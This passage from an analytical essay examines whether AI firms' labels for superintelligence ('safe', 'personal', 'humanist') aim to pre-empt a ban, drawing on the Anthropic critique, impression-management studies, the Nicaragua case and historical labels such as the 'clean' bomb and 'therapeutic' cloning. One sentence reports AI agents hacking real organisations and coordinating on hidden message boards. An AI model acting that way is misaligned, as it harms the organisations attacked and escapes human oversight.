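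Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction applies to a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding, so a very different science of AI might one day change even their answer. They are stricter than the Statement on Superintelligence mainly because they think that day is further away.

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, objects to the word "superintelligence" itself. In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published in Noema in December 2025, he argues that talk of an inevitable superintelligence is a way of exercising power. If people believe such a machine is coming, they will tend to defer to those who claim to understand it, often the people building it. They also tend to pay less attention to harms from existing systems, such as surveillance, biased decisions and poorly paid data work. He would rather treat AI as a set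 of political choices about technology that already exists.

If he is right, "safe superintelligence" misleads people even when the company means it sincerely, because it shifts the debate to what kind of superintelligence to build. The same objection applies to those campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, since they help make a hypothetical machine the main subject of AI policy. A legislature could pass such a ban without regulating today's products.

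O'Sullivan's point about deference is good and would hold however capable AI became. The contrast between speculative dangers and present harms is less convincing now, because loss of control is also a present harm when AI agents hack real organisations and coordinate on hidden message boards. Treating it as a distraction would now mean ignoring some of the evidence about existing systems that he wants people to look at.

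### "Not a safe AI company"

In November 2026 a coalition objected to the word "safe" as a description of a company. Anthropic presents itself as the most responsible of the leading labs, though it has never sold a "safe superintelligence". *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" and declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

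The Center for AI Safety organised the statement. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports three charges that it made against the company:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause.
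- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes this as a disconnect between Anthropic's branding and its conduct. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories include Aguirre and Soares, who want superintelligence stopped, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said people who disagree about almost everything could all see how dangerous a company becomes once it believes its own dominance serves "the greater good".

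In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson answered such critics in general terms, giving the same "race to the top" argument as Amodei and saying the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". The argument explains why a company worried about self-improving AI might work on it anyway, but it doesn't address the policy change or the lobbying. The delayed training run and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced on 30 November are a better reply to the charge about pauses, since Anthropic adopted both without waiting for its rivals, but they are much smaller steps than a commitment to stop when a system proves dangerous.

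The first charge is weaker than it sounds if Anthropic is right that others will build self-improving AI regardless, because a careful company might then do some good by getting there first. The charge is much stronger if Anthropic's progress makes its rivals hurry. Critics who once gave the company the benefit of the doubt now believe it does more harm than good. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Some signatories also have interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and a company that competes with Anthropic for staff or customers would gain if Anthropic's reputation for safety suffered.

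The organisers singled out Anthropic, although they say its rivals are also racing towards superintelligence. They say they chose it because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends. A developer that had promised less would have been harder to accuse of breaking its promises. On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters made a more specific demand for a ban on recursive self-improvement. The coalition's statement contains neither that demand nor a description of what a safe AI company would do. The coalition includes people who want AI stopped and people who want it faster, who could hardly have agreed on such a description.

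## Do the labels show that developers expect a norm?

Two of the three labels came before campaigners called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, and Microsoft's came soon after. These dates are compatible with the pre-emption hypothesis, but companies often choose a name before a controversy without having seen it coming. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis for a particular developer has to accept five claims:

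1. Disapproval: the bare term "superintelligence" attracted disapproval when the developer chose its label, or seemed likely to.
2. Knowledge: the developer knew this.
3. Motive: the developer chose the label for that reason.
4. Line: the label leaves the developer's own project on the acceptable side.
5. Timing: all this happened before any norm had hardened.

The hypothesis needs all five, but most of them are fairly easy to satisfy. The claim about motive is the hard one.

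### The easier claims

The claim about timing is true of all three developers, since no government has yet banned superintelligence. But it is also true of every other company that has used the word, so it isn't evidence that any of the three was pre-empting a norm.

The claim about the line is nearly as easy, because no company would choose a label that made its own product sound unacceptable. A more revealing test is whether a future regulator might draw the same line. "Humanist", as Suleyman defined it in 2025, does well on this test because his narrow systems with little autonomy resemble the ones Aguirre would permit. "Safe" matches one of the conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence, although the company Safe Superintelligence can't yet show that it meets that condition. "Personal" does badly. Most people who want a ban are worried about what superintelligence could do, and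 giving it to billions of people wouldn't reassure them, so the label is unlikely to have been chosen to win an exemption.

Whether the word "superintelligence" attracted disapproval depends on the date and the audience. In June 2024 many people feared superintelligence, including Sutskever, but people can fear a technology without thinking badly of those who work on it. By the summer of 2025 the word was fashionable. In a newsletter post, *AI*, Parekh described it as "definitely in the air" and noted that Altman was using it more often. Disapproval is easier to find in November 2025, when Albergotti wrote that the term alone was "sure to raise eyebrows in the AI safety world" and pointed to the previous month's call for a ban.

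The AI safety world is a small part of the public, though, and investors seem to have felt differently. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue AI that improves itself. "Recursive" refers to this self-improvement, which protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters wanted banned. A founder who thought "superintelligence" needed softening would not have put "recursive" in front of it.

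All three developers must have known that superintelligence had critics. Sutskever had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Suleyman asked in his launch essay what norms and laws people want. But this doesn't show that they expected the critics to win. The clearest sign that Suleyman was thinking about public hostility came in June 2026, seven months after he had announced the label, when he discussed "negative polling and political pushback" in the Decoder interview *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*.

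Motive is harder to establish because a company usually has several. For the hypothesis to be true, the expectation of a norm must have affected the choice of label. It didn't if the developer would have picked the same word anyway, even if someone at the company mentioned the expectation in a meeting.

### Defence before accusation

Organisations sometimes defend themselves before anyone has accused them, a practice researchers call anticipatory impression management. Elsbach, Sutton and Principe (1998), in *Averting Expected Challenges Through Anticipatory Impression Management*, studied how three large hospitals dealt with patients who might dispute their bills. They examined bills and letters, observed staff at work, and interviewed staff and patients. They used what they saw to build a theory, not to test one.

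The hospitals were agreeable at first. Their letters mentioned billing the patient's insurer "as a courtesy", and they designed their bills to look like credit card bills, which people were used to paying. They also made common items look reasonably priced, since patients would notice an expensive aspirin. But when patients asked for an audit, staff warned them that it might uncover charges the hospital had forgotten to include, or passed them from one representative to another until they gave up. According to *HOSPITALS DISCOURAGE CONSUMER QUESTIONING OF BILLS Study Suggests* (1998), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, these tactics often worked, and the hospitals usually didn't have to carry out their threats.

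A study of three hospitals in one urban area can't show how common such behaviour is or prove that it works. Tyler, Connaughton and colleagues (2012), in *Organizational Impression Management*, provided some of the missing evidence with two experiments that measured, among other things, how long participants spent examining a bill. The tactics reduced the number of initial challenges and kept existing ones from escalating.

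So companies can do what the pre-emption hypothesis says AI developers did, and it can work. But even this well-known study of early defence is about organisations that had already been criticised. The hospitals knew exactly which complaint to expect, because critical newspaper articles had caused a surge of inquiries about six months before the fieldwork began. Microsoft was in a somewhat similar position in November 2025, but Safe Superintelligence was not in June 2024.

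The hospitals also wanted patients to pay less attention to their bills. Developers following that example would have chosen a dull name for their work. A developer that announces it is building superintelligence instead draws attention to the most alarming thing it does.

The hospital study has better evidence of motive than we have for the AI labels, because employees explained what they were doing. One of them said, "I'm supposed to take steps to prevent patients from going up the ladder." A similar remark from someone who helped choose "personal" or "humanist" would settle most of the argument.

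It is also unclear how often companies prepare for criticism that hasn't started. Graffin, Haleblian and Kiley (2016), who studied corporate acquisitions, observe that earlier research had rarely considered organisations that expect a bad reaction to news they have not yet announced. Without a reliable estimate of that frequency, any starting probability for the pre-emption hypothesis is partly a guess.

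### What arms makers did about stigma

Arms makers have faced something closer to the stigma that AI developers might fear. Vergne (2012), in *Stigmatized Categories and Public Disapproval of Organizations*, examined how much disapproval firms in the global arms industry received between 1996 and 2007. Belonging to a stigmatized industry didn't automatically make a firm unpopular. Firms that straddled several categories, such as a missile manufacturer that also made airliners, received less disapproval because people paid less attention to the stigmatized part of their business. Managers could therefore reduce disapproval by changing which industries and customers people associated with the firm, although straddling also weakened praise.

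Vergne's findings suggest that Safe Superintelligence has the greatest need for protection, since superintelligence is its only business. It is also the only one of the three with the adjective in its name, which fits the hypothesis quite well. Meta and Microsoft don't fit, because each created a unit with "superintelligence" in its name. Both already have businesses in other categories, such as Meta's advertising and Microsoft's office software, so if they had feared a stigma, they could have let their most ambitious research go largely unnoticed among them.

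Straddling also takes more than an adjective. The missile manufacturer actually makes airliners, whereas a company can call its superintelligence "humanist" without changing what it builds. Microsoft's healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic is a better example of straddling than the label.

Companies facing a stigma can also leave the business. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of American nuclear power from 1970 to 2000, examines when firms cut back or abandon a stigmatized activity instead of managing their image. Other companies stay and argue. *Discursive struggles and contested stigma extensions* (2024) traces how the American tobacco industry became stigmatized in three phases between 1980 and 2016, while the companies resisted throughout. If superintelligence takes a similar course, an adjective chosen at the start will not settle what counts as acceptable. Executives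 who knew this history would have had little reason to expect a label to protect them much.

### Does an excuse prove a rule?

Some excuses do show that a norm exists. In the 1980s Nicaragua sued the United States for mining its ports, attacking its oil installations and supporting the contras, an armed rebel movement. The United States argued that it was acting in collective self-defence. In paragraph 186 of *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that if a state appears to break a recognised rule but appeals to an exception within that rule, its attitude serves "to confirm rather than to weaken the rule". A government that pleads self-defence accepts that using force would otherwise have been wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink similarly treat American excuses for landmines as evidence of a norm against them.

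Applied to AI, this argument would mean that a developer that says "ours is safe" admits that building superintelligence needs an excuse, and so helps to confirm a norm against it.

The Court, however, began with an existing rule. Both countries agreed that international law restricted the use of force, and the United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence. Nobody had adopted a rule against superintelligence when Sutskever named his company, so "safe" could not have been an exception to one. Anyone who infers a rule from the adjective has to assume that the adjective is an excuse, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

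Inferring a norm from the labels would also require less evidence than the International Court of Justice did. The Court held that states' declarations were not enough to establish a customary rule, and that their practice had to confirm it. States did not have to comply perfectly, but other states should generally have treated violations as breaches. Alibaba's share price rose when it announced that it wanted to build a superintelligence, which suggests that investors did not see the plan as a breach. The Court also refused to attribute to states "legal views which they do not themselves formulate". American politicians had condemned Nicaragua's ideology, but the United States had never claimed a legal right to intervene because of it, so the Court did not attribute that claim to it. The same caution applies to inferring a developer's theory of permissible superintelligence from a single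 adjective such as "humanist".

Suleyman's promise to stop developing any system that might "run away from us" came closer to stating a rule. But he was claiming that Microsoft would obey the rule, not that it deserved an exemption. He was like a driver who says he was under the speed limit, whereas the United States in the Nicaragua case was like a driver who says he was taking someone to hospital.

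The Court's reasoning could apply later if governments banned superintelligence and Microsoft argued that the ban didn't cover the humanist kind. Microsoft's argument would then help confirm the ban, even if the company had chosen the label to weaken such a norm.

### Other reasons to add an adjective

Market positioning explains much about these labels. David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *‘It’s missing something’* (2025), said the rush to claim superintelligence reflected competitive positioning more than technical breakthroughs. Goldman and Kahn called the term "better marketing than science" and described "humanist" as a deliberate contrast with the more technological goals of OpenAI and Meta. The commentator M.G. Siegler thinks Zuckerberg added "personal" so that Meta wouldn't seem to be joining a race others had already started.

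This explanation also accounts for details that pre-emption does not. It predicts that companies trying to catch up will use adjectives more than the leaders do, which is roughly what happened, and that a company will change what it uses its label to oppose when its competitors change. Meta did this when it moved from attacking automation in 2025 to attacking concentration in 2026. Microsoft has also become more direct about the contrast. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Suleyman was arguing that Anthropic's training of Claude could make AI impossible to control.

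There is also more evidence that recruitment mattered. Suleyman told Axios on the day of the launch that Microsoft was "definitely expanding the team" and wanted people with more fundamental research skills. His essay lists recruitment first among the obstacles to the project. His team page has a definition of humanist superintelligence, followed by an invitation for interested readers to get in touch. For Meta, the adjective probably mattered less, since researchers considering offers worth many millions of dollars had a more obvious reason to join. OpenAI and Anthropic have also hired excellent researchers without putting a moral adjective before "superintelligence".

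Sincere belief is the most convincing explanation of the labels for Sutskever, given his work at OpenAI, and for Suleyman. Albergotti thinks Suleyman's concern about safety is genuine because he was talking about it long before ChatGPT made such worries common. A developer can sincerely believe in a label and also use it to pre-empt a norm, but sincere belief makes pre-emption less necessary as an explanation.

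Zuckerberg's case is less clear. He had earlier committed Meta to "building full general intelligence" (Fortune, 2025), without calling it personal. He added "personal" only when he adopted the bolder term "superintelligence". He may have thought the new term needed softening, or he may just have found a better way to describe what Meta was selling.

The remaining explanation is that the labels are meant to reassure people, and Suleyman has more or less said so himself. In a Bloomberg interview reproduced by Movistar Plus+ (2025), he said Microsoft had earned its reputation by being careful over 50 years, and that 90 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, used its products. He then said that "setting out a vision of humanist superintelligence is part of that program". He was explaining the label's benefit to Microsoft in terms of customers' trust rather than a future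 ban.

Customers have good reason to want reassurance. Albergotti points out that Microsoft's customers aren't asking for superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence that was superhumanly reliable. To a bank considering giving AI access to its accounts, "humanist" suggests software that will do what the bank's employees tell it.

If Suleyman hoped to influence a future rule, he must have been thinking of other governments or a later administration, because the American government at the time needed little persuading not to ban superintelligence. David Sacks, the White House adviser, was pushing for faster AI development and less regulation. When Goldman and Kahn asked Suleyman about him, Suleyman replied that Sacks was "totally right, we should accelerate".

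Reassurance and pre-emption are easy to confuse because both involve calming people down. A company reassures customers about doubts they already have, usually to sell them something. It pre-empts a norm by influencing what a future rule will allow. Reassurance would probably appear mostly in sales material, and pre-emption in lobbying, technical standards and proposed legal definitions.

### Why choose a bolder noun?

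Moving from "AGI" to "superintelligence" was a strange choice if developers feared a stigma. The initials mean very little to most people, while "superintelligence" brings to mind films in which machines defeat humans. Developers who wanted to avoid frightening people could have kept "AGI" instead of adding "safe" to a more frightening word.

Problems with the term "AGI" are part of the explanation for the labels. According to The Verge's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword*, several chief executives had dismissed it as marketing or hype, and companies were inventing their own phrases for much the same capabilities. Fortune (2026) called the term "stubbornly amorphous" and reported that some computer scientists avoid it because nobody can define or measure it. A company that wanted to impress investors and recruits therefore had a reason to replace "AGI" with "superintelligence."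 It could then have added an adjective such as "safe" or "humanist" to reassure people alarmed by the new noun.

This reply explains the combination but weakens the hypothesis. A company that adopts the bolder noun must think its benefits outweigh any disapproval, so it can't have feared that disapproval much. The reply also attributes the change of noun to the decline of "AGI", which could have happened without developers expecting a norm.

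Another reply is that nobody can define the permitted kind of superintelligence without using the word. If a ban on superintelligence were coming, a company that had spent years promoting the "safe" kind could more easily ask for an exemption than one that had never mentioned it. But this assumes the company guessed that campaigners would choose the term "superintelligence" over "AGI" or "frontier AI". That would have been hard to guess in June 2024, when the best-known open letter had asked for a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4.

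The reply works better for Microsoft, because by November 2025 no guess was necessary. Microsoft could still have said "humanist AI", as it did in the title of its code of conduct ten months later. That would have kept the favourable adjective without naming a technology that tens of thousands of people had just asked governments to ban. That Microsoft used "superintelligence" anyway suggests it saw the word mainly as an asset.

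### How much a label should change anyone's mind

The labels fit the pre-emption hypothesis, but they are very weak evidence for it because they also fit its rivals. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose that, before seeing a developer's label, someone thinks the hypothesis has a 30 per cent chance of being true of that developer. Suppose also that a developer trying to pre-empt a norm has an 80 per cent chance of using a reassuring label, and that a developer with other motives has a 60 per cent chance, since marketing, recruitment and sincere belief also lead companies to use such labels.

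Out of 100 developers like this, 30 would be trying to pre-empt a norm, and 24 of them would use a label. Of the other 70, 42 would use one. The chance that a developer with a label is trying to pre-empt a norm is therefore:

24 / (24 + 42) ≈ 36%

So seeing the label raises the probability that a developer is trying to pre-empt a norm only from 30 to about 36 per cent. With the same numbers, the absence of a label is more informative. Six of the 30 developers trying to pre-empt a norm would have no label, compared with 28 of the other 70, so the absence of a label lowers the probability to about 18 per cent.

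The three labels together are little more evidence than one, because Meta and Microsoft chose theirs after Safe Superintelligence had set the example, and a company that follows a fashion adds little evidence about why it began. If the companies had chosen independently, and the hypothesis were a single claim about the whole industry, three labels would raise the probability from 30 to about 50 per cent. But a fair count would also include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which put no moral adjective before "superintelligence". On the same assumptions, those three cases would bring the probability down to about 11 per cent.

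Evidence would be stronger if the rival explanations made it unlikely. Suppose a company used its label in public but dropped it when talking to investors, and that companies trying to pre-empt a norm were four times as likely to do this as other companies. The odds that this company was trying to pre-empt a norm would rise from 24:42 (4:7) to 16:7, a probability of about 70 per cent. Together, the label and the company's behaviour with investors would more than double the original probability, and nearly all of the increase would come from the behaviour.

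Four times may be generous for that particular example. A company that used "humanist" only to attract customers might also drop the word in front of investors, who care more about revenue. Other kinds of evidence would be harder to explain away:

- an internal document in which staff compared possible adjectives by how well they would survive a ban
- a lobbyist's draft that used the company's own label to define which systems a law should exempt
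- testimony from someone who had helped to choose the name
- a series of changes to the label that closely followed changes in proposed legislation

The launch texts, Zuckerberg's memo and the executives' interviews contain nothing as strong as this. Researchers could compare what Meta and Microsoft tell investors, in earnings calls and securities filings, with what they tell the public. Safe Superintelligence is private, so its discussions with investors are harder to examine.

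Zuckerberg used "personal" in a memo to staff, where he would have had little need for it if he had wanted the label only for outsiders. He also said nothing there about regulation. Both facts count slightly against pre-emption, but a memo about hiring stars from rival laboratories was quite likely to leak, and he may have written it with that in mind.

The closest thing to positive evidence is that Microsoft has kept "humanist" while using "superintelligence" less prominently, as in the title of its code of conduct. In November 2026, Microsoft's magazine, The Humanist Review, published *On the Eve of Abundance*, a conversation between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *On the Eve of Abundance* describes its subject as "a future of vastly greater intelligence". But the code has to cover ordinary models as well as future ones, so "AI" is the natural word for its title, and Suleyman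 was still talking openly about superintelligence in 2026. This evidence is perhaps a little more likely under the pre-emption hypothesis, but nowhere near four times more likely. It also comes too late to be much evidence of why he chose "humanist" in 2025.

### A separate answer for each developer

| Claim | Safe Superintelligence | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disapproval | People feared the technology but rarely blamed its builders | The word was fashionable | Critics had just called for a ban |
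| Knowledge | Very likely | Likely | Almost certain |
| Motive | Little sign of it | Little sign of it at the launch | Some signs, among several other motives |
| Line | Favourable if the company can show that its system is safe | Favourable, but regulators are unlikely to adopt it | Favourable in 2025, less so for the general models of 2026 |
| Timing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The name Safe Superintelligence probably doesn't show that Sutskever expected a norm against superintelligence, because his earlier work explains the name and he chose it more than a year before the campaign for a ban began. Siegler writes that it was almost as if Sutskever knew that others were about to take over the term and wanted to make his own intentions clear first. If so, he was anticipating competitors' use of the word, which he could have done without expecting such a norm.

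The hypothesis is also probably false for Meta's original choice of "personal." The word suited a company that already had billions of users and needed a fresh start after Llama 4, and it would have been a poor basis for a legal exemption. Zuckerberg's later use of the word in policy arguments is weak evidence of what he had in mind at the start.

Microsoft is the difficult case, because Suleyman's stated reason for publishing his essay sounds a good deal like pre-emption. He wanted "to start a process" and to make clear that Microsoft was not building superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits", and the people he hoped to talk to included regulators and the public. Before turning to the laws and norms that should govern superintelligence, he also set out, "very precisely" in his words, which kind people should build. It is reasonable to conclude that he expected some sort of rules and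 hoped to influence them.

It is less clear that this expectation led Suleyman to the word "humanist". He had other reasons for choosing it, including Microsoft's reputation for caution and his own long-standing worries about control. In his article for Project Syndicate, he answers the question "Why humanism?" by praising the humanist tradition's ability to preserve human dignity. Goldman and Kahn report that Microsoft AI had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year, so the project was well under way before the October statement, and the name may also predate it. Pre-emption was quite possibly one of his motives for the essay, but he might easily have chosen the same word if nobody had called for a ban.

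## Earlier attempts to name a permitted version before a ban

In earlier disputes, governments, scientists and companies tried to keep part of a contested activity acceptable by giving that part its own name. American officials promoted a "clean" hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, and weapons laboratories later promoted "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Biologists separated "therapeutic" cloning from "reproductive" cloning, and tobacco companies sold "light" cigarettes. Of these labels, only "therapeutic" cloning still sets apart something the law permits, and only in some countries.

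### The "clean" bomb

In 1954 Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Marshall Islands, scattered radioactive debris over thousands of square miles. As Meade (2022) recounts in *Hardtack I*, a short history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the test made fallout an international concern. Pressure grew for a ban on nuclear testing.

A hydrogen bomb gets its energy from fission and fusion. Fission splits heavy atoms such as uranium and leaves radioactive fragments, a main source of fallout. Fusion joins light hydrogen atoms and leaves no such fragments. Designers need some fission to set off the fusion, but they can vary how much of the total energy comes from fission. The 1954 bomb got most of its energy from splitting uranium, according to Time's *Science* pages, whereas a "clean" bomb would use just enough fission to set off the fusion and get the rest of its energy from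 fusion.

The campaign began with Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed and tested American nuclear weapons. On 19 July 1956, he said in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss, Chairman, U. S. Atomic Energy Commission* (Strauss, 1956) that the latest tests had been important from a humanitarian as well as a military point of view, and that mass fallout was "not a necessary complement to the use of large nuclear weapons". The press soon used the word "clean", though Strauss had not.

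Strauss's motive is unusually well documented. An American general, James Gavin, had testified that large-scale bombing of Russia could kill several hundred million people in neutral or friendly countries. In a note for his files, *Release of Redwing Statements* (1956), Strauss recorded that officials considered the testimony's effect abroad "almost disastrous" and urged him to hurry. Before a meeting, the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, whispered to him that he hoped the statement would go out that day. An outsider in 1956 would have had only the press statement, so the lack of a similar note about "personal" or "humanist" is weak evidence of what the AI companies intended. Strauss was also responding to existing alarm more than trying to preempt criticism.

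By 1957 the clean bomb had become an argument against a test ban. On 24 June Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, visited President Eisenhower with two colleagues, Ernest Lawrence and Mark Mills. Two days later Eisenhower predicted "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years, according to the *Notes for Chapter Nineteen* of Brotherhood of the Bomb, a history of the weapon's makers. The scientists argued that they could finish such a bomb only by testing. This gave people who wanted less fallout a reason to oppose a ban, even though a ban would have ended fallout from tests.

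Even the main figure for how "clean" the bombs were was confusing. In *The President's News Conference* of 3 July, Eisenhower (1957) said American bombs were already "96 percent clean", which he explained as giving off 4 per cent of the fallout of the original bomb. *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957) records that two weeks later he had to telephone Strauss to clear the matter up, and learned that the percentage referred to yield, the energy of the explosion. On that reading, a 10-megaton bomb that was 96 per cent clean would still get 400 kilotons of its energy from fission. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, so one such clean bomb would leave roughly as many fission products as 27 Hiroshima bombs.

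The name caught on anyway. At the same briefing, Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's chief of staff, said it was amazing how quickly the public had adopted the idea of a clean bomb. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the clean bomb "a stupid thing" to discuss.

The promoters also faced a physical problem. Fusion releases fast neutrons, which make the surrounding earth, air and water radioactive even if the bomb leaves few fragments. One proposal was to line the bomb with boron to absorb the neutrons, but boron could capture only slow ones, and the material that would slow them produced radioactive carbon. *Brotherhood of the Bomb* quotes a weapons designer as saying, "So you're back where you started from." A later item on *Time*'s Science pages reported findings from a Navy laboratory and concluded that a bomb could be "clean in one way and dirty in another".

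The armed forces had little use for clean bombs either. In May, the Atomic Energy Commission (1957) had promised that weapons with much less fallout would enter the stockpile. But Herbert York, who ran Teller's laboratory at Livermore in California, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, far too heavy for the missiles then on order. His laboratory was meanwhile designing a small, light hydrogen bomb that would fit a missile and produce much more fallout.

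Senator Clinton Anderson said that if the Commission believed its own claims, it would test some clean bombs. In *The President's News Conference* of March 1958, Eisenhower (1958) invited the United Nations to choose scientists to watch such a test in the Pacific. The U.S. Department of State's *Draft Presidential Statement* had described a bomb "better than 90% free" of fallout, but Eisenhower made only the vaguer claim that fallout would be "drastically reduced".

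To convince the visitors, the United States would have had to let them compare the bomb's total yield with its fission yield. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Declassification of Information Relating to Shot Pinon of Operation Hardtack* discussed releasing both figures. Los Alamos and the Defense Department objected that foreign scientists who examined the debris would learn American secrets. By mid-July, six countries had accepted the invitation, while the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia had refused. The government then cancelled the demonstration, which Meade attributes to both secrecy and a lack of international interest. In August, Eisenhower announced a one-year suspension of all American tests, including clean ones.

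A successful demonstration might not have changed much. Fallout frightened people in neutral countries more than anything else about the bomb, but a clean bomb would still have burned and flattened the city beneath it. The idea had not fully persuaded Eisenhower, its most prominent spokesman, either. At the news conference where he praised clean bombs, he also said that the political and psychological benefits of a disarmament agreement justified going ahead with one, even at some scientific loss.

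### "Peaceful" nuclear explosions

In July 1957, Eisenhower had also mentioned using clean explosives to dig tunnels and move mountains. The Atomic Energy Commission set up Project Plowshare that year to develop such uses, and it ran until 1975, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*. Its supporters proposed using nuclear blasts to dredge harbours, cut canals and release natural resources.

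Of these cases, Plowshare is the closest to what the pre-emption hypothesis claims about AI. Barletta (2001), in *Pernicious Ideas in World Politics*, traces the idea of peaceful nuclear explosions to Teller and his colleagues at Livermore, who developed it partly to prevent a ban on weapons testing. A treaty could hardly forbid all nuclear explosions if some were good for civilization. Officials at the State Department and elsewhere warned that the idea would give other countries a pretext for building bombs. Barletta argues that Teller's side usually won because only the weapons scientists could claim to know what the explosives would do.

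The promoters of peaceful nuclear explosions got their exception in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and formalized a norm against the spread of nuclear weapons that had been forming during the 1960s. Countries without nuclear weapons feared missing an important technology and insisted on a guarantee that they would share in its benefits, as Gilinsky (2024) explains in *More on nuclear treaties*. Article V gave them that guarantee, but they would receive the explosions as a service while the nuclear powers kept the devices.

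India stayed outside the treaty. In 1974 it exploded a nuclear device and called the test peaceful. Raja Ramanna, who had led the work, said in 1997 that it had been a bomb. Barletta finds that in India, Brazil, Australia and South Africa, the "peaceful" label let supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons work on the same programme, because each could hold a different view of its purpose. The label was therefore not simply a lie told by one side. "Safe superintelligence" may have a similar effect inside a company. Someone who fears superintelligence and someone eager to own one can both join, and they need not settle their disagreement until the system works.

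After the Indian nuclear test, the United States had to say whether it thought anyone could tell a peaceful nuclear explosive from a weapon. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts* gave embassies arguments against the suggestion that Washington now thought this was possible. The department's account of a 1976 treaty with the Soviet Union, *Treaty Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, states more bluntly that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a weapon and that of a peaceful explosive.

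Because inspectors couldn't identify a peaceful device, that treaty classified explosions by place. Any underground blast outside the weapons test sites counted as peaceful, whatever its purpose. It could not exceed 150 kilotons, the same limit the two countries had agreed for weapons tests, and neither side could use it to develop a new explosive. For the larger of these blasts, the other side could send observers with measuring equipment. A country therefore gained almost nothing by calling an explosion peaceful, so both sides could accept the term.

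The exception formally lasted until 1996, when governments negotiated a comprehensive test ban that covers weapon tests and "other nuclear explosions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it still isn't in force, so the exception is closed in principle but not fully in law. By the 1990s, few people wanted to use it. The Soviet Union had set off more than a hundred peaceful explosions, but Plowshare never dug a harbour or a canal, and people didn't want to live near one made with nuclear explosives.

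### "Therapeutic" cloning

In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. A norm against cloning people formed almost at once. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning, and governments in Europe began drafting prohibitions.

Researchers wanted to keep a related procedure legal. They would replace the nucleus of an egg with one from a patient's cell, let the resulting embryo grow for a few days and extract its stem cells, which can turn into many kinds of tissue. Tissue made this way would match the patient, so the body might not reject it. Researchers called this procedure "therapeutic" cloning, and called producing a baby "reproductive" cloning. Patients' organisations campaigned for therapeutic cloning because they hoped it would lead to treatments for diabetes, Parkinson's disease and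 spinal injuries.

Opponents objected to the word "therapeutic" in "therapeutic cloning" because nobody had yet treated a patient this way and the procedure was not therapeutic for the embryo. In 2002 the US President's Council on Bioethics chose the clumsier "cloning-for-biomedical-research". Some supporters disliked the word "cloning" itself, and in the same year three leading American scientists proposed "nuclear transplantation" as a replacement in a *Science* article titled "Please Don't Call It Cloning!" They evidently thought that no adjective could make "cloning" acceptable, and some AI executives may feel the same way about "superintelligence".

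For the first few days, an embryo that a researcher clones for its stem cells is the same as one that a clinic might use to start a pregnancy. Inspectors could not tell the two apart, just as they could not tell a peaceful nuclear device from a weapon. But producing a cloned baby requires the further step of placing the embryo in a woman's womb, and lawmakers could ban that step without banning anything before it.

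Britain did this in 2001. Regulations allowed licensed researchers to create embryos to study serious disease, though an existing rule barred them from keeping any embryo longer than 14 days. Later that year Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. The offence applies even if the purpose is therapeutic. A secret implantation would be hard to catch at the time, but licensed laboratories have to account for their embryos, and a genetic test could identify a cloned child.

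The distinction was less successful internationally. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning alone, while the United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban research cloning as well. Neither side got a treaty, and in March 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration asking governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration isn't binding, and Britain, which voted against it, continued to license cloning research. Other countries, including Belgium, Sweden and Singapore, also permit research cloning and forbid reproductive cloning, while Germany, France and Canada prohibit both.

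The therapies have mostly not arrived. A South Korean team claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have extracted stem cells from cloned human embryos, but it had faked its results, and nobody succeeded until 2013. By then researchers could make similar cells from skin, without an embryo. So the permitted version survived partly because it had a clear boundary and partly because few people used it, which left opponents with little to campaign against.

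### "Light" cigarettes

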